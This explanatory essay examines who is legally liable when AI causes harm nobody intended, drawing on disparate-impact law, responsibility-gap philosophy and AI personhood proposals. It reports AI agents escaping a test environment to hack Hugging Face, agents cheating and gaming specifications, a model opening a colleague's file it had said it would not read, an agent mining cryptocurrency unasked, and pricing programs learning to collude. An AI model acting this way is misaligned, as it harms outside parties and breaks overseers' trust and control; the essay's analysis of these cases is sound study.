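# Responsibility for AI harm that nobody intended

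## How the law assigns blame when nobody meant the harm

Unintended harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that an AI system's behavior causes without anyone involved aiming at it or wanting it. It is hard to decide who should answer for such harm, because much of the law of blame depends on what a person had in mind, and here the people involved had something else in mind or nothing at all.

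In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Apple promoted the card and Goldman Sachs ran it. He blamed sex discrimination and suspected the bank's algorithms. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or in the pattern of results, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

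The other case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. The test used AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and act on other systems without approval of each step. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. About 700 agents took part, according to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards. The allegations are unproven. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), a company spokesman objects that the suit singles OpenAI out over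 a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

No one has shown that anybody at Goldman Sachs set out to give women less credit, or that anybody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The cases differ in most other ways. The credit complaint concerned a pattern across many routine decisions, each of which might look sound by itself, while the attack was a single flagrant episode. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, describes several recent operations that prosecutors would charge as felonies if a person had carried them out.

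### How an AI system comes to do what nobody asked

Programmers wrote the rules of older software by hand, so they could usually trace a strange result to one of those rules. In a machine-learning system, the rules come from training on data, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales. Even the system's developers find it difficult to know why it produced a particular output.

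Decisions based on past data can repeat an old inequality. Lenders use a person's credit history to predict how that person will handle more credit. The New York regulator found couples who shared their finances but had different credit histories, for instance because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. A model that has no information about sex will still tend to favor the spouse with the fuller history. If that is more often the husband, women as a group will get lower credit limits, even though nobody chose that outcome and every input was accurate.

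Trouble can also start with the instructions. People leave out whatever they take for granted, and a system may then follow the instructions as written at the expense of what was left out. Researchers call this specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that a model's developers or users did not intend but that scores highly on the measure in use. In one of the paper's tests, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter and does not have enough valid sales to meet its quota. It can reach the quota by logging a colleague's sale as its own, or a sale with too large a discount. This was among the tests that models gamed most. The paper also compares four pairs of models in which one version had extra reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards answers that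 score well. That version gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version without the extra training.

Phan and colleagues found the same tendency in newer systems. They gave nine agents hard assignments, planted an opportunity to cheat near each one, and measured overall cheating rates from 11% to 78%. Because the opportunities were planted, these rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues point out that an interviewer can expect independent work without listing every forbidden act. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the agents' instructions could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, so the person who wrote a loose instruction is only part of the explanation.

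Sometimes an AI system's goal is clear enough but its method is unexpected. AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players of the board game Go, once adopted a strategy that nobody had taught it and that expert observers thought unwise, but the strategy turned out to be sound. In July 2026, AI agents found a way into another company's computers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the AI "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". Such behavior is also hard to explain afterwards. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked.

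### The people in the chain

A developer builds or trains the system. A vendor may adapt it and sell it on, and a deployer, such as a bank or an employer, uses it in its own work. Often a user also types the request or relies on the answer. The victim may be that user or someone who never dealt with any of these parties.

Each role can be split further among several companies. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes a language model that one company trains, a second refines and a third offers to the public. The paper proposes that each company's duty depend on its part in the product. The public may not know which company played which part. Advertisements called the Apple Card "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs made the lending decisions. In the July attack, OpenAI had built the models and was running them itself, so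 the argument there is much more about whether OpenAI did anything wrong than about which company should be held responsible.

### The ladder of mental states

American criminal law takes its standard vocabulary for degrees of fault from the *Model Penal Code*. Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains that the Code is a model that many legislatures have adopted in whole or in part, and is not itself law. The Code defines four mental states, from most to least blameworthy, and allows for some offenses that require none.

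| Mental state | Test | A dog owner on that rung |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | Orders the dog to attack a visitor |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | Wants only to give the dog some exercise, but lets it loose among visitors knowing that it will bite one |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has seen the dog lunge at strangers and opens the door anyway |
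| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Has never noticed the lunging, which any careful owner would have |
| None | The person's state of mind does not matter | Keeps the dog behind a sound fence, and it gets out all the same |

Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness, so carelessness alone is a crime only if the legislature has made it one. Criminal negligence under the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, while an ordinary failure to take reasonable care is normally enough in a suit for damages.

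The Code applies its test to each element of an offense separately. California alleges that OpenAI *knowingly* tested its technology without the necessary safeguards. A company could know that its safeguards were inadequate without knowing that an attack would follow. On the Code's scale, it would then have acted knowingly with respect to the safeguards and at most recklessly with respect to the attack.

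Outside criminal law, people often have to pay for harm that they did not intend. In December 2018, a dog bit Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, as she delivered a package to a house in New York State. The dog had slipped past one of its owners at the door, and he pulled it off her. The lower courts dismissed her suit, but the New York Court of Appeals reinstated it in *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025), allowing her to pursue two claims that do not require intent to harm. Owners who knew or should have known that their dog had a tendency to endanger people are strictly liable for the resulting harm, even if they were careful that day. Other owners can still be liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable care. The court did not decide whether Flanders should win on either claim.

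Strict liability for a dog still depends on some warning, though the warning can be slight. Under New York law, growling or snapping may be enough without any earlier bite, and two other postal workers swore that the dog used to slam into the window and try to bite them through the glass. The court also had to overrule its own 2006 decision, which had barred negligence claims against owners of domestic animals. It did so partly because the old rule made liability depend on what owners knew, which gave them little reason to find out what their animals might do. A rule that excused AI companies for whatever they had not discovered would have the same flaw.

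### Compensation, penalties and punishment

How much a defendant's mental state matters depends on the purpose of the proceeding. A civil claim for compensation shifts the cost of an injury from the victim to somebody else, and it can succeed without proof of intent. Regulatory action enforces duties owed to the public. An authority can investigate, order changes or seek a penalty, often without a victim who can prove a loss. The New York inquiry into the Apple Card was a regulatory action, and California's suit is close to one, since the state's attorney general brought it and alleges danger to the public. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind because it condemns people as well as penalizing them, and may send them to prison.

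One incident can lead to all of these, with different results. Hugging Face might recover its losses from OpenAI even if no prosecutor could convict anyone. The Code defines an "act" as a bodily movement, so an agent's break-in is not an act. A prosecutor would have to build the case on what some person or company did or failed to do, and in what state of mind. The Law Commission gives an example of how such a case can fail. A company lets an AI system write to investors, and some of the statements are false. In the Commission's paper, as quoted by the news site PPC Land, "no humans checked the outputs before they were sent". If the offense requires knowledge that the statement was false, no employee meets that requirement.

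### Causation

A claimant also has to connect the defendant's conduct to the harm, which raises a factual question and a legal one. The factual question is whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had behaved properly. The legal question is how far responsibility should extend, because every event has more causes than anyone could be blamed for. The dog owners' mailbox was missing on the day Flanders called, which may have helped bring her to the porch, but nobody would hold them liable for the bite because of that. Courts may also find the defendant not liable if something independent and unexpected, called an intervening cause, comes between the conduct and the harm.

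With a credit model, the factual question can be the harder one. An applicant would have to show that a faulty pattern, rather than her debts or a missed payment, lowered her limit. This is harder with some systems than others. Goldman Sachs was able to name the factors behind every decision the New York regulator asked about. In the July attack, part of the factual question is easy, because the break-in would not have happened without the test. But if the fault lies in missing safeguards, a claimant must show that better ones would have stopped the agents. The legal question is also open. According to PPC Land's account of the Law Commission's paper, defendants might argue that an output nobody predicted is an intervening cause. That argument has some force when a system does something wholly unlike what it normally does. But it cannot be enough that the system acted by itself, because a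 dog also lunges by itself, and New York's courts do not excuse the owner for that.

### What should stand in for intent?

Ayres and Balkin think that existing law can already deal with such harm. Courts can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or they can ignore intention and hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would do this even where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human actor. They argue that these requirements exist largely to protect human liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. This argument is persuasive when the outcome is damages, but weaker for criminal punishment, because the person facing prison is an engineer or a manager whose liberty is at stake.

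*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead sets out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's own conduct as intentional, for particular purposes and without making the system a legal person. Some AI behavior does look intentional. In one of Phan and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein and came across the location of a colleague's work. It wrote that it should not look at or copy that work, then opened the file in its next command. A person who did this would be on one of the top two rungs of the ladder. Ayres and Balkin would reply that today's AI agents do not have intentions the way humans do. Even a finding that the model "knew" would not settle which human or company should pay.

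There may be cases in which no one should be held liable for harm caused by AI, or in which existing law holds no one liable. The Law Commission, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, calls these "liability gaps", and some philosophers argue for a deeper responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Those who reject that conclusion still have to explain what makes a company answerable for a harm that none of its people wanted. It might be the unequal result itself, a lack of care, a defect in the product, the agent's conduct counted as the company's own, or the breach of a duty already set by a legislature. The choice of test decides who pays, because a company that took every reasonable precaution is liable under some of these tests but not others.

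## The view that nobody can fairly be blamed, and proposals to make the AI itself liable

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which no person could fairly be held responsible, morally or legally. A company could use that conclusion to argue that it is not liable because its AI caused the harm on its own, though some statutes now bar this "autonomy defense". Matthias did not intend his argument for that purpose. The Irish Times (2023) reports that he thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

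### Matthias's argument

The argument starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose how to act on them. With ordinary machines, this condition determines who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the candle's maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

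Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be fairly blamed for the harm it causes. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases common. Suppose the Mars vehicle steers itself, judging new ground by how closely it resembles ground it has already crossed, and again falls into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound, that the code was correct, and that the decision was based on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars.

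Matthias traces this loss of control from hand-written software to systems that learn. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can only test the network and watch what it does. A system that keeps learning by trial and error while in use must make mistakes to improve. An elevator still adapting to a building's traffic might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him to miss an important meeting. Its maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but could not have predicted that particular delay.

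Human supervision does not always help, because some machines work too fast to supervise and others are used in places that have no expert. Matthias does not think society will give up such machines. If nobody has enough control and the machines stay in use, society must either blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with the harm.

The argument's weak step is from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody could control the risk of errors". People can be responsible for running a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. Matthias considers a maker that knows that, say, 97% of its elevators run close to their best performance, but dismisses the case in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against error. In another footnote, he concedes that the maker might be responsible for selling the elevators without properly advertising their dangers. That is a large concession,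 because lawsuits over products often depend on what the seller knew and disclosed.

### Autonomous weapons and "many hands"

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks who should be put on trial. Blaming the programmers may be unfair if they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. An autonomous system can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they would for an artillery shell that lands off target. Sparrow accepts that comparison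 for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. The gap in responsibility is therefore a reason not to deploy them, and it doesn't excuse anyone who does. The concession about artillery also limits the argument, because a credit model that misjudges an applicant is unpredictable in roughly the way a shell is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a harder case, since nobody is known to have directed them at that company. But OpenAI was still running them on a task it had set, so they were hardly like grown children who had left home.

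In 1996, another philosopher, Helen Nissenbaum, had described four other barriers to accountability for computer systems. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, list them. Many people may contribute to one outcome (the problem of "many hands"), developers may shrug off errors as unavoidable "bugs", people may use the computer as a scapegoat, and owners may benefit from their software without being liable for it. Matthias's claim that learning systems must make mistakes could easily serve as a more respectable version of the excuse about bugs.

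The problem of many hands is different from a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, explains the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the design was poor. Several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out how much each was to blame. In a true responsibility gap, no investigation could find a culprit because there is none. Much AI harm probably resembles the ferry disaster, because many companies can have a part in one system. Better records would make it easier to divide the blame in those cases.

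### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people can answer for the choice to release an unpredictable system. The handbook chapter argues that developers who hand decisions to a system they often cannot predict must think even harder than other designers about what might go wrong. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage", arguing that an AI system cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. This does not quite answer Matthias, who could agree that the machine bears none and still ask whether it is fair to blame the humans. The decision to release is a better ground for blame, because a company that knows it cannot predict its system still controls whether to put it where it can hurt people.

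That reply fails when releasing the system was the right thing to do. Matthias describes a program for detecting lung cancer, used in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, and everyone knows its limits. A healthy patient is told that she has cancer. If the designers were careful and the clinic had nothing better, it is hard to say that anyone acted wrongly. This does seem to be a gap in blame, though a much narrower one than Matthias claims.

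The patient might still receive compensation, because legal liability does not always require moral blame. Matthias mostly treats the two together, which is the argument's main weakness as a guide to law. A legislature can make the program's maker pay for false alarms without holding the maker morally at fault. It can also spread the cost through insurance, which Matthias mentions, along with taxation, as a way to share the cost of blameless accidents. Whether such a patient is compensated depends on a decision about who should bear losses, and the unpredictability of neural networks does not determine that decision.

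Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), proposes a kind of responsibility that does not depend on blame or liability to pay. If a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and what care he took. Kiener's rule is that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything right. If the lorry drives itself, the rule could cover software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users, so the problem is too many responsible people rather than too few. The rule gives victims a right to an explanation, but a driver who shows that he took care escapes both blame and liability to pay, so Kiener has not shown that somebody is always to blame.

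Other philosophers would assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015) that someone could accept a prestigious office on condition that they answer for whatever the machine does. Schulzke replies to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Both ideas depend on the person held responsible having real power. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with AI practitioners, describes "nominal responsibility", where the person responsible on paper has no authority to intervene.

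A few writers accept the gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option is bad. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem that accountability for groups of humans and AI agents is impossible under formally specified conditions. The theorem applies to the law only where legal accountability matches the paper's definition.

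### Crimes without a guilty mind

Criminal law is less able to set blame aside because it usually requires a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through online labor platforms to do the physical work. Neither the user nor the developer intended an illegal scheme, and the workers may not know what they are part of. The agent planned everything, but the law does not recognize it as a person or as having a mind. Krook concludes that a crime has occurred but that possibly nobody is liable for it.

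English law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. In *Saunders and Archer*, a husband poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, and she passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, and his wife was what lawyers call an "innocent agent". The rule works well when a user orders an AI agent to commit a crime and the agent hires unsuspecting helpers, because the user can be held guilty of what the helpers did. It doesn't work for the pyramid scheme, which has no guilty person at the top.

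Krook moves too quickly from a lack of intent to a lack of liability. Many offenses require only recklessness, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that a developer wanted a pyramid scheme. It could be enough to prove that a particular person knowingly took an unjustifiable risk of such crimes. That gets easier as incidents accumulate. Krook mentions an agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked. Developers who have read such reports cannot easily claim that they never considered the possibility. But the liability gap remains for offenses that require knowledge or intent.

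Krook would fill the gap with new offenses. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. People who knowingly bypass an AI agent's safeguards would commit an offense based on intent. This last proposal fits ordinary ideas of guilt, but strict liability for the workers is much harder to defend. In another of Krook's examples, an AI agent planning a terrorist attack hires one person to buy a backpack and another to buy tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal and looks harmless. Convicting the person who bought the backpack would close the gap by punishing someone plainly innocent, the injustice Matthias warned about. Krook's limit to commonly known risks might protect that person, but then nobody may be liable for the errand.

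### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Competition law provides a civil example in which the missing element is an agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms each left pricing to a learning program. In each round, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, which they could base on the previous round's prices, and earned the resulting profit. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates each price's long-run profit and revises the estimates by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their pricing strategies stabilized.

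The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% (normal competition) to 100% (the firms acting as a single monopolist). The programs usually ended up between 70% and 90%. In the paper's main setting, the figure was about 64% with three firms and 56% with four. High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The rival cut its own price in response, much as cartel members discipline a cheat, and over the next several rounds both prices rose back to about where they had been.

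Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with pricing agents built on models such as GPT-4. These also reached above-competitive prices, within a few hundred rounds, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices rose. Both studies used simplified markets, and real ones are less stable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that some of the apparent collusion comes from programs exploring too little to find a more profitable lower price. Customers overpay whether the high prices come from collusion or from too little exploration.

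Customers may have no remedy when pricing programs keep prices high. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and European Union law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". Rivals who watch each other and keep their prices high without any understanding between them generally break neither law. Two managers who separately install programs and tell them to maximize profit have not agreed on anything.

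Recent legal changes mostly concern a different arrangement, in which competitors use the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip did not unlawfully restrain trade by separately deciding to license software from one vendor. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an anticompetitive agreement or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes conspiracy claims easier to bring. Because the algorithm must be one that two or more parties use, firms that each have a separate program, as in the 2020 experiment, would probably escape this law too.

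This gap in liability is real, but the programs' autonomy did not create it. Human managers who quietly follow each other's prices are not liable either. Lawmakers accepted this when such coordination was hard to sustain. If software makes it easy, they can regulate the software or the prices without first deciding whether anyone is to blame.

### Making the AI itself liable

If no human or company can fairly be held responsible, the law could make the AI system itself liable for compensation. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution did not bind the Commission and presented the idea as a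 long-term option.

In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter opposing the European Parliament's proposal to give robots legal personality. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and they rejected the comparison with companies, which are legal persons but have people who represent and direct them. The European Commission did not propose the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament said that legal personality for AI was unnecessary. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI personhood.

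Newer proposals are more limited. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could be open to lawsuits without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. The paper compares the agent to a ship, whose owner can be far away or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can have it seized and sold. A court might similarly take an AI agent's capital or "arrest" its software.

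Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read the law on ships differently. A suit against a ship or a cargo lets the court bind everyone who has an interest in the property, including owners it cannot find. When the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, for example, nobody thought that the casks had done wrong. This reading seems the better one, and it makes maritime law a precedent for seizing an AI system's assets but not for making the system a legal person. Alexander and colleagues do take personhood seriously for some advanced future systems, because they expect the law to become incoherent if it treats such systems purely as things.

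Both readings assume there is something to seize. A ship is worth a lot of money and can only be in one place. Many AI agents own nothing, and a developer may be able to run another copy of the software after a court has seized the first. If an AI agent causes $1 million in damage and holds $50,000, a judgment against it leaves the victim $950,000 short. Giving the agent more money or requiring insurance would help, but whoever funds it or pays the premiums would then bear the cost. If the victim can claim only against the AI agent, personhood caps its owner's liability, which would give a company a reason to assign its riskiest work to the AI agents with the least money.

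Roman law faced a similar problem with enslaved people, who were not legal persons but often conducted business. As Mukherjee and Chang explain, a master could give a slave a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. This arrangement is often compared to limited liability, but creditors still had a claim against the master, up to the value of the fund or for the full debt if the slave had acted on the master's orders.

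Fines may also fail to deter an AI agent. A fine can influence a company because its managers and shareholders want to keep the money. An AI agent might be trained to avoid fines, but then the fine works by influencing the people who train it, and the law could penalize them directly. One practitioner interviewed for *No One to Blame* doubted there was any point in punishing a machine that nobody can rehabilitate. The case for personhood is therefore strongest for an AI agent that has money and no traceable owner, and weaker when the agent is owned by a company such as OpenAI or Goldman Sachs, which is easy to find and can pay.

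Mukherjee and Chang would use an AI's behavior as evidence about the people behind it, without making the AI a legal person. The system's goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care. A court would then trace each of these back to the choices of developers, deployers and users. This avoids the problem of suing an AI that has no money to pay damages. The inference needs caution, though, because a system may pursue a goal that none of those people gave it, which is how the problem of unintended harm arose.

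### Whom people blame

Ordinary people are willing to blame a machine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated the person and the AI separately from 0 to 100. Average blame ratings depended heavily on who chose the illegal method.

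| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants gave an AI system that decided to hack a blame score of 74, which is high but lower than the score for a person who made the same decision. The AI's score was about the same whether it had chosen only the method or the goal as well.

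Another experiment added the developer. When the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, participants saw the developer and the AI as causing the losses about equally. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. People can evidently blame a machine and its maker at the same time, at least when the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total.

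Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a business's data. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of the two cases they judged. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

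When participants divided the blame again without the AI, they often did not give all of its share to the company that deployed it. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of that share went to the victim or the user. This is partly arithmetic, because everyone's percentage rises if the remaining parties keep the same proportions. A stricter measure that allows for this gave a figure of 27%. One participant at first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI removed, the victim's share rose to 25% and the deployer's fell to 30%. Some participants may have changed their minds when asked again, and the participants did not deliberate together as real jurors do.

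Such shifts would cost victims money. Where courts reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault, raising that share from 10% to 25% takes $15,000 off the compensation for a $100,000 loss. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. Real verdict forms do not list the AI as a party, so a juror who privately blames it has to assign that blame to someone else, and nobody else in the courtroom would know.

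## The view that unequal results are enough: disparate impact

In the United States, a company can be liable for discrimination that nobody there intended. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating people differently on purpose because of a protected trait such as sex or race, from disparate impact, which is an unequal result for a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. A plaintiff who claims disparate impact does not have to prove intent. But the unequal result alone does not decide the case, because the company can still defend the rule as necessary to its business.

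### From *Griggs* to *Inclusive Communities*

The disparate impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power's hiring rules required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements kept out Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had directed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

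Duke Power may have intended to discriminate. It had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would sharply narrow the doctrine, cites this history to argue that *Griggs* was about a serious risk of hidden intent. The history may explain why the justices were suspicious, but they took the finding of no intent as given and held that it did not excuse the company.

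In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaska salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other employees were white. The justices ruled that those numbers were not enough, because an employer liable for raw percentages might adopt racial quotas. Plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity and persuade the court that the practice lacked a business justification.

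Congress reversed the second of these requirements in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and left the first alone. The Act sets out the elements of a disparate-impact claim and assigns the burden of proof for each, so in employment the doctrine no longer depends on how the Court read the original statute. The Office of Legal Counsel says Congress "acquiesced" in *Griggs*, which understates what Congress did.

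The Fair Housing Act has no such amendment, but in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a case about where a state agency placed subsidized housing, the Court held that the Act also covers disparate impact. Under the Court's conditions, plaintiffs must meet a "robust causality requirement", defendants must have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies, and liability targets "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, also covers disparate impact.

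### The three steps

Under the 1991 Act, the plaintiff must first show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Courts use similar steps in housing cases.

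Suppose a bank lends only to people with ten years of credit history, and this rule excludes more women than men. A woman who sues would point to the rule and the difference in approval rates. The bank would answer with data showing that people with longer histories repay more reliably. She might then propose that the bank also count years of rent payments, and show that this predicts repayment equally well while excluding fewer women.

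A "particular practice" is harder to name when a model combines hundreds of inputs. Under the 1991 Act, if a plaintiff can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A neural network seems to fit that description, though a company could reply that its engineers can remove one input at a time and see what changes. Job seekers have already brought a disparate-impact claim over hiring software in *Mobley v. Workday*.

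### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for deciding when a disparity is large enough to matter. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below four-fifths, or 80%, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

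Suppose a screening model passes 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The women's pass rate of 42% is 0.70 times the men's rate of 60%, so the model fails the test. It would have needed to pass 480 women to reach the 0.80 threshold.

The ratio can mislead in both directions. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 0.80. With so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance. But a lender that approves 95% of men and 77% of women passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it turns down women more than four times as often as men. The Guidelines therefore let agencies also consider statistical and practical significance. The Guidelines apply only to employment. Analysts often calculate the same ratio for loans, but passing does not protect a lender from liability.

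### How a model that never sees sex can disadvantage women

A lender might delete sex from its data to prevent this. The deletion protects the lender against most claims of disparate treatment, because the model then treats a man and a woman with identical files the same way. The model can still have a disparate impact, because it can favor whichever spouse has the fuller credit history.

In the following invented example, the model approves 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 30% of those with a short one, whether they are men or women.

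| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a long credit history | 700 | 400 |
| Approved with a long history | 560 | 320 |
| Approved with a short history | 90 | 180 |
| Total approved | 650 | 500 |

In the example, the approval rate is 50% for women and 65% for men, a ratio of 0.77. The whole difference arises because fewer women have long histories.

Deleting the length of the credit history may not help much either. The number of past accounts, the age of the oldest card and whether the applicant has a mortgage all carry some of the same information, and a model that learns from data will use whichever of them still predicts repayment. A model with more inputs has more possible substitutes. A lender could remove every input that correlates with sex, but it might then have little left to predict repayment with.

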